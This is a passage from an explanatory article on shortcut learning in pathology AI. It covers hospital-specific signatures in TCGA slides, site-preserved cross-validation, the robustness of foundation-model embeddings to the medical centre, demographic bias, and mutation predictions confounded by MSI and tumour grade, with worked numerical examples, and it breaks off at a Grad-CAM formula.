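Much pathology research depends on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of over 20,000 slide images from many hospitals and tissue banks. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied over 3,000 TCGA patients across six types of cancer.

In breast cancer, patients at different hospitals differed in every characteristic the team compared, including ancestry, hormone-receptor status, mutation of the TP53 gene and the proportion whose disease progressed within three years. Tumour stage differed between hospitals in all six cancers. A model that could recognise the hospital could therefore use that information to help predict nearly anything a researcher might ask it to.

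Howard and colleagues trained a network that easily recognised the hospital from tiles of tumour. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in clear-cell kidney cancer. Differences between patients explain only a small part of this performance, since a network given their clinical characteristics instead of the images averaged 0.623.

The usual countermeasure is stain normalisation, which shifts the colours of each image towards a common reference. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, including conversion to greyscale. The AUROC for recognising the hospital fell modestly but stayed above 0.850 with every method and in every cancer. Normalisation brought some colour statistics closer together but had little effect on texture. They measured texture by counting how often pixels of two given brightness levels lie side by side. They advise against normalising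 it too, because texture is closely tied to tumour biology.

A network can tell slides apart by their stain alone. In a simulation, researchers took 69 slides from a single contributor, the University of Pittsburgh, and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 of them by up to 5%. A network identified the altered slides with an AUROC of 1.00. Normalisation reduced the AUROC to 0.934 at best.

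Training a network to classify cancer may even strengthen the institution's signature in its features. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the network trained on ordinary photographs identified the institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from the network trained to classify cancer types on TCGA. Any training on tissue might have produced some of that increase, but an increase would also be expected if knowing the institution helps a network classify the cancer.

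### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

Researchers often test a model by cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, three groups called folds, train on two of them, test on the third, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. If they ignore the hospital when dividing the patients, every large hospital will have patients in all three folds. The model can then learn a hospital's signature in training and use it to score higher on the test.

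Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, in which all of a hospital's patients go into the same fold. Whole hospitals are lumpy, though, and a careless assignment could put most of the mutated tumours into one fold. A solver therefore looks for the assignment with the smallest error:

$$\text{Error}=\sum_{f}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{s} m_{s,c}\,n_{s,f}-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s} n_{s,f}\Big)^2,\qquad \sum_{c} m_{s,c}=1 \ \text{ for every hospital } s$$

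Here $n_{s,f}$ is the number of patients at hospital $s$ in category $f$ (mutated or not mutated, for example), and $k$ is the number of folds. The variable $m_{s,c}$ is 1 if hospital $s$ belongs to fold $c$ and 0 otherwise, and the condition on the right puts each hospital in exactly one fold. The bracket compares the number of patients a fold has in a category with the number it would have if the folds were perfectly balanced.

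Suppose six hospitals each contribute 40 patients, and the numbers with the mutation are 30, 10, 20, 20, 25 and 15. A balanced fold of two hospitals would have 40 patients with the mutation and 40 without. Pairing the hospitals in the order listed makes every fold balanced, so the error is 0. Pairing 30 with 25, 20 with 20 and 10 with 15 instead gives folds with 55, 40 and 25 patients with the mutation, and the error is 900.

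The researchers then train and test as usual, except that no hospital appears in both the training and test sets. They also run ordinary cross-validation on the same patients. The difference between the two AUROCs is an estimate of how much the shared hospitals contributed to the ordinary result.

Howard and colleagues separated the hospitals when testing predictions of 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. The AUROC fell by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 characteristics that were predictable under ordinary cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectable with the hospitals separated.

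| Characteristic | Cancer | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genomic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Progression within three years | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
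| Mucinous growth pattern | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Predictions mostly held up for characteristics with a well-established appearance under the microscope, such as tumour grade and the distinction between lobular and ductal breast cancer. They also held up for several that a pathologist can't identify from a slide, such as BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer and TP53 mutations in several cancers, so the results don't discredit mutation prediction as a whole. But the failures are concentrated among characteristics that nobody can check by eye. Survival predictions are also unreliable, and *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) likewise points to survival models for which patterns specific to the medical centre were predictive.

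A drop under this split is only an estimate. Some of the mutations were rare, so chance alone could change the AUROC substantially, and the values well below 0.5 in the table look more like noise than a finding. The split can also erase a real biological association that occurs at only one hospital. Like any test at new hospitals, it misses correlations that most hospitals share.

### What foundation models changed

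Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine foundation models in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* and found that they had not learned to ignore where a slide came from. Foundation models had seemed promising because developers train them on slides from many hospitals and often vary the colours on purpose.

The team embedded tiles from known hospitals and trained simple classifiers to predict the hospital from the embedding alone. One was a linear classifier, which only weights the numbers in the embedding and adds them up. It was almost always right on Camelyon16, a set of lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals. On lung cancer tiles from five TCGA contributors, where guessing would be right about 20% of the time, it was over 90% accurate for most of the models. After stain normalisation, it was still over 97% accurate on Camelyon16 and over 80% accurate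 on the TCGA tiles for most models. The hospital was generally easier to identify from the embeddings of the newer models, which do better on medical tasks, than from those of the older ones.

A classifier trained to find the hospital can exploit even a faint trace, so these results don't establish how prominent the trace is. To measure prominence, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at each tile's nearest neighbours, the tiles whose embeddings resemble its own most closely. Their robustness index compares how many neighbours share the tile's tissue class with how many share its hospital:

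$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_j=c_i)}$$

The index $i$ runs over all tiles and $j$ over the $k$ nearest neighbours of tile $i$. The class is $y$, the hospital is $c$, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the equation in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The study used 50 neighbours, but ten are enough to see how it works. Take a breast cancer tile from hospital A with these neighbours:

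| | Breast cancer | Another cancer |
|---|---|---|
| From hospital A | 4 | 3 |
| From another hospital | 2 | 1 |

Six neighbours share the tile's cancer type and seven share its hospital, so this tile alone would give 6/7, or about 0.86. The full calculation adds up each count over all tiles before dividing. A value below 1 means that the hospital influences which tiles are close together more than the cancer type does.

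Of the ten models in the study, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than its predecessor, Phikon, at 0.84.

The four neighbours that match on both counts are in both the numerator and the denominator, so they pull the ratio towards 1 whatever the model is like. A later benchmark, PathoROB, avoids this with an index from 0 to 1. It leaves out neighbours that match the tile on both counts or on neither, and gives the share of the rest that have the same class but come from a different hospital. In the example, that is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. A value under 0.5 means that the hospital has more influence than the tissue class. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), PathoROB covers 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres.

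*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a follow-up study in which Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 foundation models. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to do better, but none was fully robust. Normalising the stain and correcting the embeddings for differences between centres did not, even together, eliminate the loss of performance from one centre to another.

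The best scores have risen slightly since then. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.892 for its own model, against 0.861 for Virchow2 and 0.469 for Phikon-v2. The gap between HERO and Phikon-v2 was wider on the Camelyon slides, where they scored 0.836 and 0.019. When a Phikon-v2 neighbour there matched in only one respect, that was nearly always the hospital. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that one hospital's tiles are markedly more purple than the other's. That difference may explain why these slides are so difficult.

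HERO's developers work for Caris Life Sciences, a company that sells cancer testing, and they evaluated their own model. Their report nevertheless includes a less favourable result. They used PLISM, a collection in which laboratories stained and scanned the same tissue in different ways, and checked whether a tile's match was among its ten nearest neighbours. It was 79% of the time when the scanner differed, 42% when the stain differed, and 28% when both did. No other model in the comparison did better on any of the three.

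Retraining an existing model also helps. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes additional training that raised every model's average PathoROB index by 0.048 to 0.366 and only slightly reduced how well the embeddings separated tissue classes. The improved scores clustered around 0.9. The best embeddings of 2026 therefore still carried information about the hospital, but that information no longer dominated them as it had in most models two years earlier.

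### Race, sex and age

A patient's background can become a shortcut, just as a hospital can, if the slide reveals it and the diagnosis varies with it. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Contrastive learning enhances fairness in pathology artificial intelligence systems*, a study led from Harvard Medical School. According to the school's own account, Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, they tested four pathology models on slides of 20 cancer types and compared accuracy by self-reported race, gender and age. Accuracy was unequal in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

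The researchers offer three explanations. Some groups contributed fewer slides, so the models had less to learn from. But gaps also appeared where the numbers were similar, probably because some cancers are more common in certain groups, which makes the models better at diagnosing them in those groups. The models may also pick up the visible effects of a mutation that drives the cancer and treat them as a sign of the cancer type, which works less well in a population where the mutation is rarer.

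Kun-Hsing Yu, the senior author, attributes the inaccuracy to models that extract demographic information from the slides and rely on it. The unequal accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because a model trained on too few slides from one group will do worse on that group even if it cannot recognise the group.

In the TCGA breast slides, Howard and colleagues could no longer predict ancestry once they had separated the hospitals. The earlier predictions had largely relied on the signature of the hospitals where patients of that ancestry had been treated. In colorectal cancer, however, the prediction mostly survived, so the tissue may carry some sign of ancestry, or the remaining hospitals may have resembled one another. The slides in the Harvard study also came from many institutions, so the same doubt applies to them.

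The team's remedy, FAIR-Path, trains the models with contrastive learning, which teaches a network which images to treat as alike and which to treat as different. The network learns to emphasise differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. According to Caruso, this reduced the disparities by around 88%. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, puts the reduction at "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result rather than the typical one. Both figures are relative, so a gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to a little over 1. They do not show whether the disadvantaged group gained accuracy or the other group lost some.

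Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports on a 2024 study in which standard pathology systems performed differently across demographic groups and larger foundation models narrowed some of the differences.

How much this matters varies greatly between tasks, at least in other kinds of medical images. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found gaps under 2% by age and sex in skin images. In photographs of the eye, the rate of missed retinopathy (damage to the retina) differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between the sexes.

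### Why a decodable signal may go unused

When a classifier can recover the hospital from an embedding, the information is available to any disease model that uses the embedding. The disease model may still ignore it. Imagine an embedding of just two numbers, $t$ for the tissue and $h$ for the hospital, and a disease score

$$s = w_t\,t + w_h\,h.$$

Anyone can identify the hospital from $h$, whatever the weights are. But if $w_h$ is 0, the hospital has no effect on the score. A real embedding can also contain a signal that goes unused.

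To show that a model uses such a signal, a test needs images in which the signal and the disease suggest different answers. Kömen and colleagues used Camelyon16 to assemble four training sets of 30,000 tiles, half of them cancerous. In the balanced set, each of the two hospitals supplied equal numbers of cancerous and normal tiles. The other sets were increasingly lopsided, up to one in which all the cancer came from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other. For all four sets, the test tiles reversed that last arrangement, with the cancer coming from the hospital that had supplied the normal tissue.

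After balanced training, classifiers built on the foundation models were over 90% accurate. After the most lopsided training, accuracy fell below 50%, and to around 20% for some models. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so these classifiers must have been relying on the hospital, which now led to the wrong answer. Stain normalisation helped, but accuracy in the most lopsided case stayed below chance.

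On the intermediate training sets, newer models such as UNI and Virchow held up better than older ones, although the hospital was generally easier to decode from their embeddings. How easily the hospital can be decoded is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier will rely on it. The experiment shows only what classifiers do when a researcher builds the correlation into the data. How much a finished product relies on the hospital depends on the data used to develop it.

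Researchers can check a finished model by looking at patients who don't fit their hospital's pattern. Of the hospitals that contributed breast slides to TCGA, only the University of Chicago had mostly patients of African ancestry. Howard and colleagues found that models trained with ordinary cross-validation wrongly assigned African ancestry to its European patients more often than models trained without that hospital's slides. Reliance on the hospital's signature would produce this pattern of errors. The evidence is thin, though, because only three of the 20 patients were of European ancestry, and the 2,206 tiles are far from independent.

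De Jong and colleagues examined errors in a similar way. Their classifier gives a tile the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so neighbours of the wrong type cause its mistakes. If the hospital had no effect, a fifth of these wrong-type neighbours would come from the tile's own hospital. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. For this kind of classifier, a poor robustness index leads directly to wrong answers. A classifier that learns its own weights could give the hospital less weight, so a poor index is only a sign of possible errors that testing would have to confirm.

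The most direct test is to change the signal without changing the tissue, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink. In pathology, that means staining or scanning the same specimen differently, or simulating the change. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate it in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*. They shift an image's staining towards known, measured targets and record how the model's performance changes, which ties any loss to a specific property of the stain.

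Such tests don't always find a problem. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, tested seven models in controlled staining and scanning experiments. Several of the foundation models, particularly UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, were robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This suggests that an embedding can shift with the stain without changing the diagnosis.

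A laboratory can restain a slide but cannot change the ancestry or age of the patient it came from, so much of the evidence on demographic signals has to come from comparing different patients. Those patients usually differ in hospital and tumour as well.

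## Answers that come from correlated tumour features

Even a model that responds only to the tumour, and not to the hospital or the stain, can reach its answer for the wrong reason. The risk is greatest when the model predicts a mutation. Some mutations tend to occur together, and many are more common in tumours that look aggressive, so a model can score well by recognising a feature that usually accompanies the mutation. Testing the model on hospitals it wasn't trained on doesn't expose this, because many of the same features occur together at most hospitals.

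### Why models predict mutations from routine slides

Many cancer drugs work best against tumours with a particular molecular feature. Laboratories normally look for these features by sequencing DNA or staining for specific proteins. Jang, Yim and Lee (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, note that these tests can be slow and costly, many hospitals lack them, and a small biopsy may not contain enough tissue. But almost every cancer patient already has an H&E slide. They review 110 studies that tried to get molecular information from slides of digestive-system cancers.

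The idea is plausible because a mutation can change how cells grow, and therefore how the tissue looks. The most studied case is microsatellite instability (MSI) in bowel cancer. Cells in these tumours can no longer repair certain DNA copying errors, which accumulate in short repetitive stretches called microsatellites. MSI tumours tend to look different from others, and software can detect them fairly well. Niehues, Quirke and colleagues (2023) report in *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* that one such product, Owkin's MSIntuit CRC, received European approval in 2022.

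A tumour's mutations are not independent of one another. A cell that has stopped repairing its DNA collects many of them. Natural selection within the tumour also makes some pairs of mutations common, because each makes the other more useful, and other pairs rare, because both give the same advantage and the second adds little. The training label records only whether one gene is mutated, so any visible feature that tends to accompany that mutation will help the model fit the label.

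### A BRAF model that detects only MSI

BRAF is a gene whose protein helps to trigger cell division, and a mutation can leave the protein permanently switched on. Suppose a hospital has slides from 1,000 bowel cancers:

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Microsatellite-stable | 51 | 799 | 850 |
| Total | 126 | 874 | 1,000 |

A model detects only MSI, though its developers believe it predicts BRAF mutations. It gives every MSI tumour the same high score and every stable tumour the same low score. We calculate its AUROC for BRAF by pairing each of the 126 mutated tumours with each of the 874 unmutated ones (110,124 pairs) and counting how often the mutated tumour has the higher score.

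The model ranks a pair correctly when the mutated tumour has MSI and the unmutated one is stable, which happens in 75 × 799 pairs. It ranks a pair the wrong way round when the mutated tumour is stable and the unmutated one has MSI, which happens in 51 × 75 pairs. In all the other pairs, both tumours have MSI or both are stable, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{75\times 799+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(75\times 75+51\times 799)}{126\times 874}=\frac{59{,}925+23{,}187}{110{,}124}\approx 0.75$$

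Among the 150 MSI tumours, the model gives every tumour the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same is true among the 850 stable tumours. An oncologist who already has the MSI result therefore learns nothing about BRAF from this model.

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that confusing the two features would misdirect treatment. They explain why in their replies to the journal's referees, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. MSI is a strong sign that a tumour will respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors, such as pembrolizumab, which help the immune system attack the cancer. For tumours with the BRAF V600E mutation, doctors instead combine drugs that block the BRAF signalling pathway with one that blocks EGFR, a receptor for growth signals. If the hospital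 treated patients based on the model's predictions, the 75 with MSI and no BRAF mutation could receive drugs against a mutation they don't have, and the 51 with a stable tumour and a BRAF mutation would miss the drugs that target it.

Testing the model at another hospital would not reliably reveal the problem, because its AUROC there depends on how strongly BRAF and MSI are correlated in the local patients. Two more invented hospitals illustrate this.

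| Hospital | MSI tumours with BRAF mutation | Stable tumours with BRAF mutation | AUROC for BRAF, all patients | AUROC within each MSI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 of 150 | 51 of 850 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Weaker link | 15 of 150 | 51 of 850 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Stronger link | 120 of 150 | 17 of 850 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A developer who happened to validate the model at the hospital with the stronger link would report that it performed better on new patients, and only the last column shows that it never detected BRAF.

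### What Dawood and colleagues found in real cohorts

Dawood and colleagues looked for this pattern in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial (womb lining) cancer. They first used odds ratios to measure which biomarkers go together in each cohort. In the invented hospital, the odds of a BRAF mutation are 75 to 75 among MSI tumours and 51 to 799 among stable ones, so the odds ratio is about 15.7. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the two features tend to exclude each other.

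For each pair of biomarkers, the team used Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the two were unrelated. With many pairs, some will look associated by chance, so the team also controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the pairs declared significant. When a biomarker or clinical feature was significantly associated with the biomarker a model predicted, the team stratified the patients by it and measured the AUROC again within each group.

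They applied this to several kinds of model. CLAM uses attention-based multiple-instance learning, and SlideGraph∞ treats the slide as a graph of connected tissue regions. In response to a reviewer, the team added models built on TITAN, a foundation model that was pretrained on 330,000 slides and produces one embedding for a whole slide. They trained a logistic regression on these embeddings for one biomarker at a time, and a small neural network to predict several at once.

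All of these models performed differently depending on the status of associated biomarkers. In colorectal cancer, the AUROC for MSI fell substantially when the team split patients by BRAF status, and BRAF predictions showed a similar pattern when the team split them by MSI status. In breast cancer, predictions of oestrogen-receptor status, which guides hormone treatment, were markedly worse for tumours with a CDH1 mutation.

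A lower AUROC in a subgroup could be an accident of which patients ended up in it, so the team also used permutation tests. A test of this kind measures how large a drop chance alone would produce. On the invented hospital, it could work as follows:

1. Calculate the model's AUROC for BRAF in the real MSI group of 75 mutated and 75 unmutated tumours. It is 0.5.
2. Ignore MSI status, and draw 75 mutated and 75 unmutated tumours at random from the whole 1,000.
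3. Calculate the AUROC in this random group, and repeat the draw thousands of times.
4. Count how often a random group does as badly as the real one.

About 95% of the random groups would have an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.80, and almost none would fall to 0.5. The random groups have the same numbers of mutated and unmutated tumours as the MSI group, so the MSI group's small size cannot explain the drop. The test does not show why the MSI group is different.

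### Independent evidence from bowel cancer

Three years earlier, Niehues and colleagues had published results from slides of 2,190 British patients. Their best image model predicted BRAF mutations with an AUROC of 0.82. They also trained and tested separate models within each MSI group, where MSI cannot help to distinguish one patient from another. The AUROC for BRAF fell to 0.73 among MSI tumours and 0.66 among stable ones. The AUROC for predicting MSI stayed higher, falling from 0.94 overall to 0.89 among patients without a BRAF mutation and 0.78 among those with one, though this last figure has a margin of error of ±0.15.

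The BRAF results within each group are still above 0.5, so the slides probably contain some information about BRAF besides MSI. That information may reflect the patient's age, sex or tumour location rather than an effect of the mutation. A model given only these three variables, with no image, reached 0.77 for BRAF, and a slide may show signs of any of them.

*Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to predict many genetic alterations at once. The study covered 1,912 patients from seven cohorts. The model predicted mutations that usually accompany MSI, including those in BRAF and RNF43, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88 in new patients. For TP53, KRAS and APC mutations, which are more typical of tumours without MSI, the AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.72. How well the model predicted a gene's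 mutations therefore depended heavily on whether they accompany MSI.

The team then divided patients into four groups by MSI status and by whether the gene was mutated, as in the table for the invented hospital. For BRAF and the other genes whose mutations accompany MSI, the scores mostly followed MSI status, so stable tumours with a mutation tended to score too low and MSI tumours without one tended to score too high. For BRAF and RNF43, mutated stable tumours still scored slightly higher than unmutated stable ones, which again suggests a weak signal beyond MSI.

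Leaving the MSI labels out of training is unlikely to prevent this. When Gustav and colleagues trained a second version of the model without them, its AUROC for BRAF hardly changed, going from 0.83 to 0.82 in one cohort and from 0.77 to 0.76 in another. MSI is still visible in the tissue, and detecting it still helps the model predict the labels for the other genes.

An earlier paper, *Deceptive learning in histopathology* (Shahamatdar, Saeed-Vafa and colleagues, 2022), reached a harsher conclusion. It analysed the visual strategies that models learn, to see which tasks lead to trustworthy strategies and which to deceptive ones. It found tumour detection, which pathologists do routinely by eye, to be reliable, but not molecular profiling from H&E slides. That conclusion is probably too strong if applied to every biomarker. MSI predictions worked reasonably well in most of the British patients,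 and the BRAF results within each MSI group are weak but better than guessing.

### Tumour grade as a hidden predictor

Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a tumour looks under the microscope. High-grade tumours differ from low-grade ones in ways any image model can detect, and they have different mutations. A model can therefore predict a mutation partly by estimating the grade, which is already in the pathologist's report.

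Dawood and colleagues examined this with mutations of TP53, a gene that normally restrains the growth of damaged cells. The models learned from endometrial cancers in TCGA, the public collection with the strong site signatures. The team evaluated them there by cross-validation and then on patients from another collection, CPTAC. These are the AUROCs with TITAN embeddings, from the replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering:

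| Model | TCGA, all cases | TCGA, high-grade | CPTAC, all cases | CPTAC, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TP53 only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Within TCGA, restricting the test to high-grade cases lowered the logistic regression's score by 0.06, so grade explains only part of its performance there. The drop between collections is much larger. The team attributes it to a change in how TP53 mutations correlate with grade, since the mutations are more frequent in TCGA's high-grade tumours and less frequent in CPTAC's.

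That explanation fits the figures for all cases better than those for high-grade cases. An AUROC within a single grade compares mutated with unmutated tumours of that grade, so it does not depend on how common the mutation is in other grades. A model that detected only grade would score 0.5 among high-grade tumours in both collections. Something else must have contributed to the fall from 0.77 to 0.53, such as another tumour feature that accompanies TP53 in only one collection, or a difference in how the laboratories prepared the slides. The same doubt applies to a larger fall reported in the replies, where the AUROC of a TP53 model among high-grade cases dropped from 0.70 in TCGA to 0.36 in CPTAC. Reliance on grade could not by itself push a model below 0.5 within one grade, although a small number of cases could.

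The breast cancer results are easier to interpret. The team trained separate TP53 models within each grade, again with TITAN embeddings and logistic regression. The AUROC was about 0.73, against 0.84 for a model trained on all grades together. The separate models could not use differences between grades, so the gap is a rough estimate of what those differences contributed. It may be too high, because each separate model was also trained on fewer patients.

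A simpler check is to compare the image model with a predictor that uses only the grade. According to the University of Warwick's announcement of the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, AI systems scored just over 80% on certain tasks and grade alone scored around 75%. The announcement calls these figures accuracy, but they are probably AUROCs, the measure the study mainly used. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports that grade-only models sometimes performed almost as well as the complex ones.

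A small gap means that the image model adds little for a hospital that already records grade. It doesn't prove that the model relies on grade, since two predictors can reach similar scores from different information. Researchers can test this by combining the two and checking whether the combination does better than grade alone. Niehues and colleagues ran a similar test with age, sex and tumour location. Among the British patients, adding these to the image left the AUROC for BRAF at 0.82. Among 2,448 German patients, the AUROC was 0.78 with the clinical data alone, 0.81 with the image alone and 0.85 with both. The image and the clinical data shared much of the same information, but each added something in the German patients.

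### What the reviewers disputed

The reviewers for Nature Biomedical Engineering raised several other explanations for the results. One suspected that the particular models were at fault and cited published work in which models that consider several variables together performed well. The team responded with the TITAN experiments. The network trained on several biomarkers did better than the logistic regression on the CPTAC patients, but it was still much weaker among high-grade cases. Dawood and colleagues concluded that predicting biomarkers jointly helps but is not enough. They also observed that earlier studies had typically reported performance over all patients without checking whether it was stable across subgroups.

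Another reviewer suggested that differences between patient populations, rather than between tumours, might explain the pattern. The team compared breast cancer patients with and without each biomarker and found only small differences in age and sex, and at most a moderate difference in race. Differences in grade were larger. When they repeated the analysis in 717 White patients, the AUROC for oestrogen-receptor status was 0.85 overall and 0.66 among grade 1 tumours. Race therefore cannot explain the whole drop, though other differences between patients could still contribute.

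The same reviewer wondered whether the models had too few examples of each combination of mutations. The team accepted that this was part of the difficulty but doubted that larger datasets would solve it, because a dataset would need examples of nearly every combination that can occur. If the models lacked enough patients with a BRAF mutation and no MSI, they had little opportunity to learn what a BRAF mutation looks like on its own, so the results do not show that it is invisible. For a hospital considering one of these models today, it makes no difference whether the mutation is invisible or the models had too few examples to learn it.

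### Can a correlated feature still be useful for triage?

One reviewer asked why an oncologist would accept a model's prediction that is right 90% of the time when a standard stain shows directly whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors. Dawood and colleagues agree that such models should not replace molecular tests, but think that, used with caution, they can help decide who needs one. For that purpose, a model that responds to a reliable correlate of a mutation, rather than to the mutation itself, could be good enough, provided that a laboratory test follows.

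In MSI prediction, for example, Niehues and colleagues chose a low threshold so that their model would miss few cases. Among 1,774 British patients, it flagged 236 of the 245 with MSI and cleared 899 patients, 9 of them wrongly. About half the patients could have skipped the molecular test. Jang and colleagues report that an earlier system, from 2022, could rule out up to about 52%. But a threshold may not transfer to other patients. At the same setting, Niehues and colleagues' model found 96.3% of MSI cases in Britain and 90.5% in Germany.

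The MSI detector from the invented example would be a poor triage tool for BRAF. If the hospital tested only the patients it flagged, it would find 75 of the 126 BRAF mutations and miss the other 51 (40%). All 51 would be in patients with microsatellite-stable tumours, for whom immunotherapy is also less likely to work. The AUROC of 0.75 does not show that the missed cases are all in this group.

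The same model could still help a researcher who needs some BRAF-mutated tumours but not all of them. Testing only the patients it flags would find a mutation in one of every two tests, compared with about one in eight if every patient were tested. However, every tumour found this way would also have MSI, so researchers running a drug trial in these patients could not tell whether they responded because of BRAF or because of MSI. Dawood and colleagues therefore advise trial designers to include, where possible, patients in whom the biomarker varies independently of the features that usually accompany it.

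A model that relies on a correlated tumour feature is acceptable for triage if it misses few cases, the correlation holds in the hospital's own patients, and the model improves on information the hospital already has. The hospital can check all three without knowing how the model works, but it has to measure them within subgroups of patients.

### A shortcut or a harder group?

A drop in performance within a subgroup may mean only that the subgroup is harder, not that the model used a shortcut. Suppose a model uses no shortcut and responds to the effect of the mutation itself. If the scores of mutated and unmutated tumours form two bell curves of equal width, with centres one standard deviation apart, its AUROC is about 0.76. If high-grade tumours are so disorderly that their scores have twice the standard deviation, the same effect gives an AUROC of only about 0.64 among them.

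Results from small subgroups can also be misleading. In a subgroup with 15 mutated and 15 unmutated tumours, a model with a true AUROC of 0.75 will often score between about 0.57 and 0.93. Permutation tests and confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, but they do not show whether a model scores lower in a subgroup because it relies on a shortcut or because those tumours are harder to classify.

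The most informative patients are those with either the suspected shortcut feature or the mutation, but not both. In the BRAF example, these are the 51 stable tumours with the mutation and the 75 MSI tumours without it. A model that detects only MSI would score every tumour in the second group above every tumour in the first, so its AUROC for BRAF in these patients would be 0. A model that responds to BRAF but predicts poorly on some tumours would have an AUROC closer to 0.5, but not systematically below it. The scores that Gustav and colleagues report were misleading in just these two groups, which is better evidence of reliance on MSI than a drop in performance within the MSI group would be.

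Retraining within the subgroup can show whether there is a BRAF signal to learn. If a model trained only on stable tumours predicts BRAF well, the signal was there and the original model relied on MSI instead. If it predicts poorly, the signal may be faint or absent, or the training set may have been too small. To check whether the training set was too small, researchers can train another model on equally few patients drawn from all groups.

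A second cohort helps if the correlation between the mutation and its companion feature is stronger or weaker there. A group that is hard to classify because its tumours look disorderly should be about equally hard in both cohorts, provided the slides are of similar quality. But a shortcut's contribution to the overall AUROC will rise or fall with the correlation, as it did across the three invented hospitals. Changing one feature of an image while leaving the rest alone would be a more direct test than these comparisons between patients.

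All the comparisons need patients whose tumours have one of the correlated features without the other, and such patients can be very rare. Among microsatellite-stable tumours, Gustav and colleagues could examine 39 with a BRAF mutation, nine with a ZNRF3 mutation and three with a BMPR2 mutation. Their model predicted BMPR2 mutations with an AUROC of at least 0.75, but three patients are far too few to show whether it detects anything other than MSI.

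## Heatmaps and how to test them

A heatmap requires only a trained model and a single slide, whereas comparing subgroups can require data from very rare patients. The heatmap shows which regions were scored as important, so anyone can see whether they fall on the tumour or on a pen mark. However, different methods of computing these scores can disagree about the same slide.

### How the three main kinds work

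Attention maps require almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the weights and software only has to colour the tiles by them. In transformers, tiles exchange information through several layers of attention, so the software must first merge the layers into one weight per tile.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. The simplest, a saliency map, colours each pixel by the size of that change. Innani and colleagues describe saliency maps as noisy, sensitive to slight colour changes and prone to emphasising edges. Grad-CAM gives a smoother picture by working at a late layer of the network, which holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a grid to get that pattern's weight, then adds up the weighted grids:

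$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{c}_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \alpha_c A^{c}_{ij}\Big)$$

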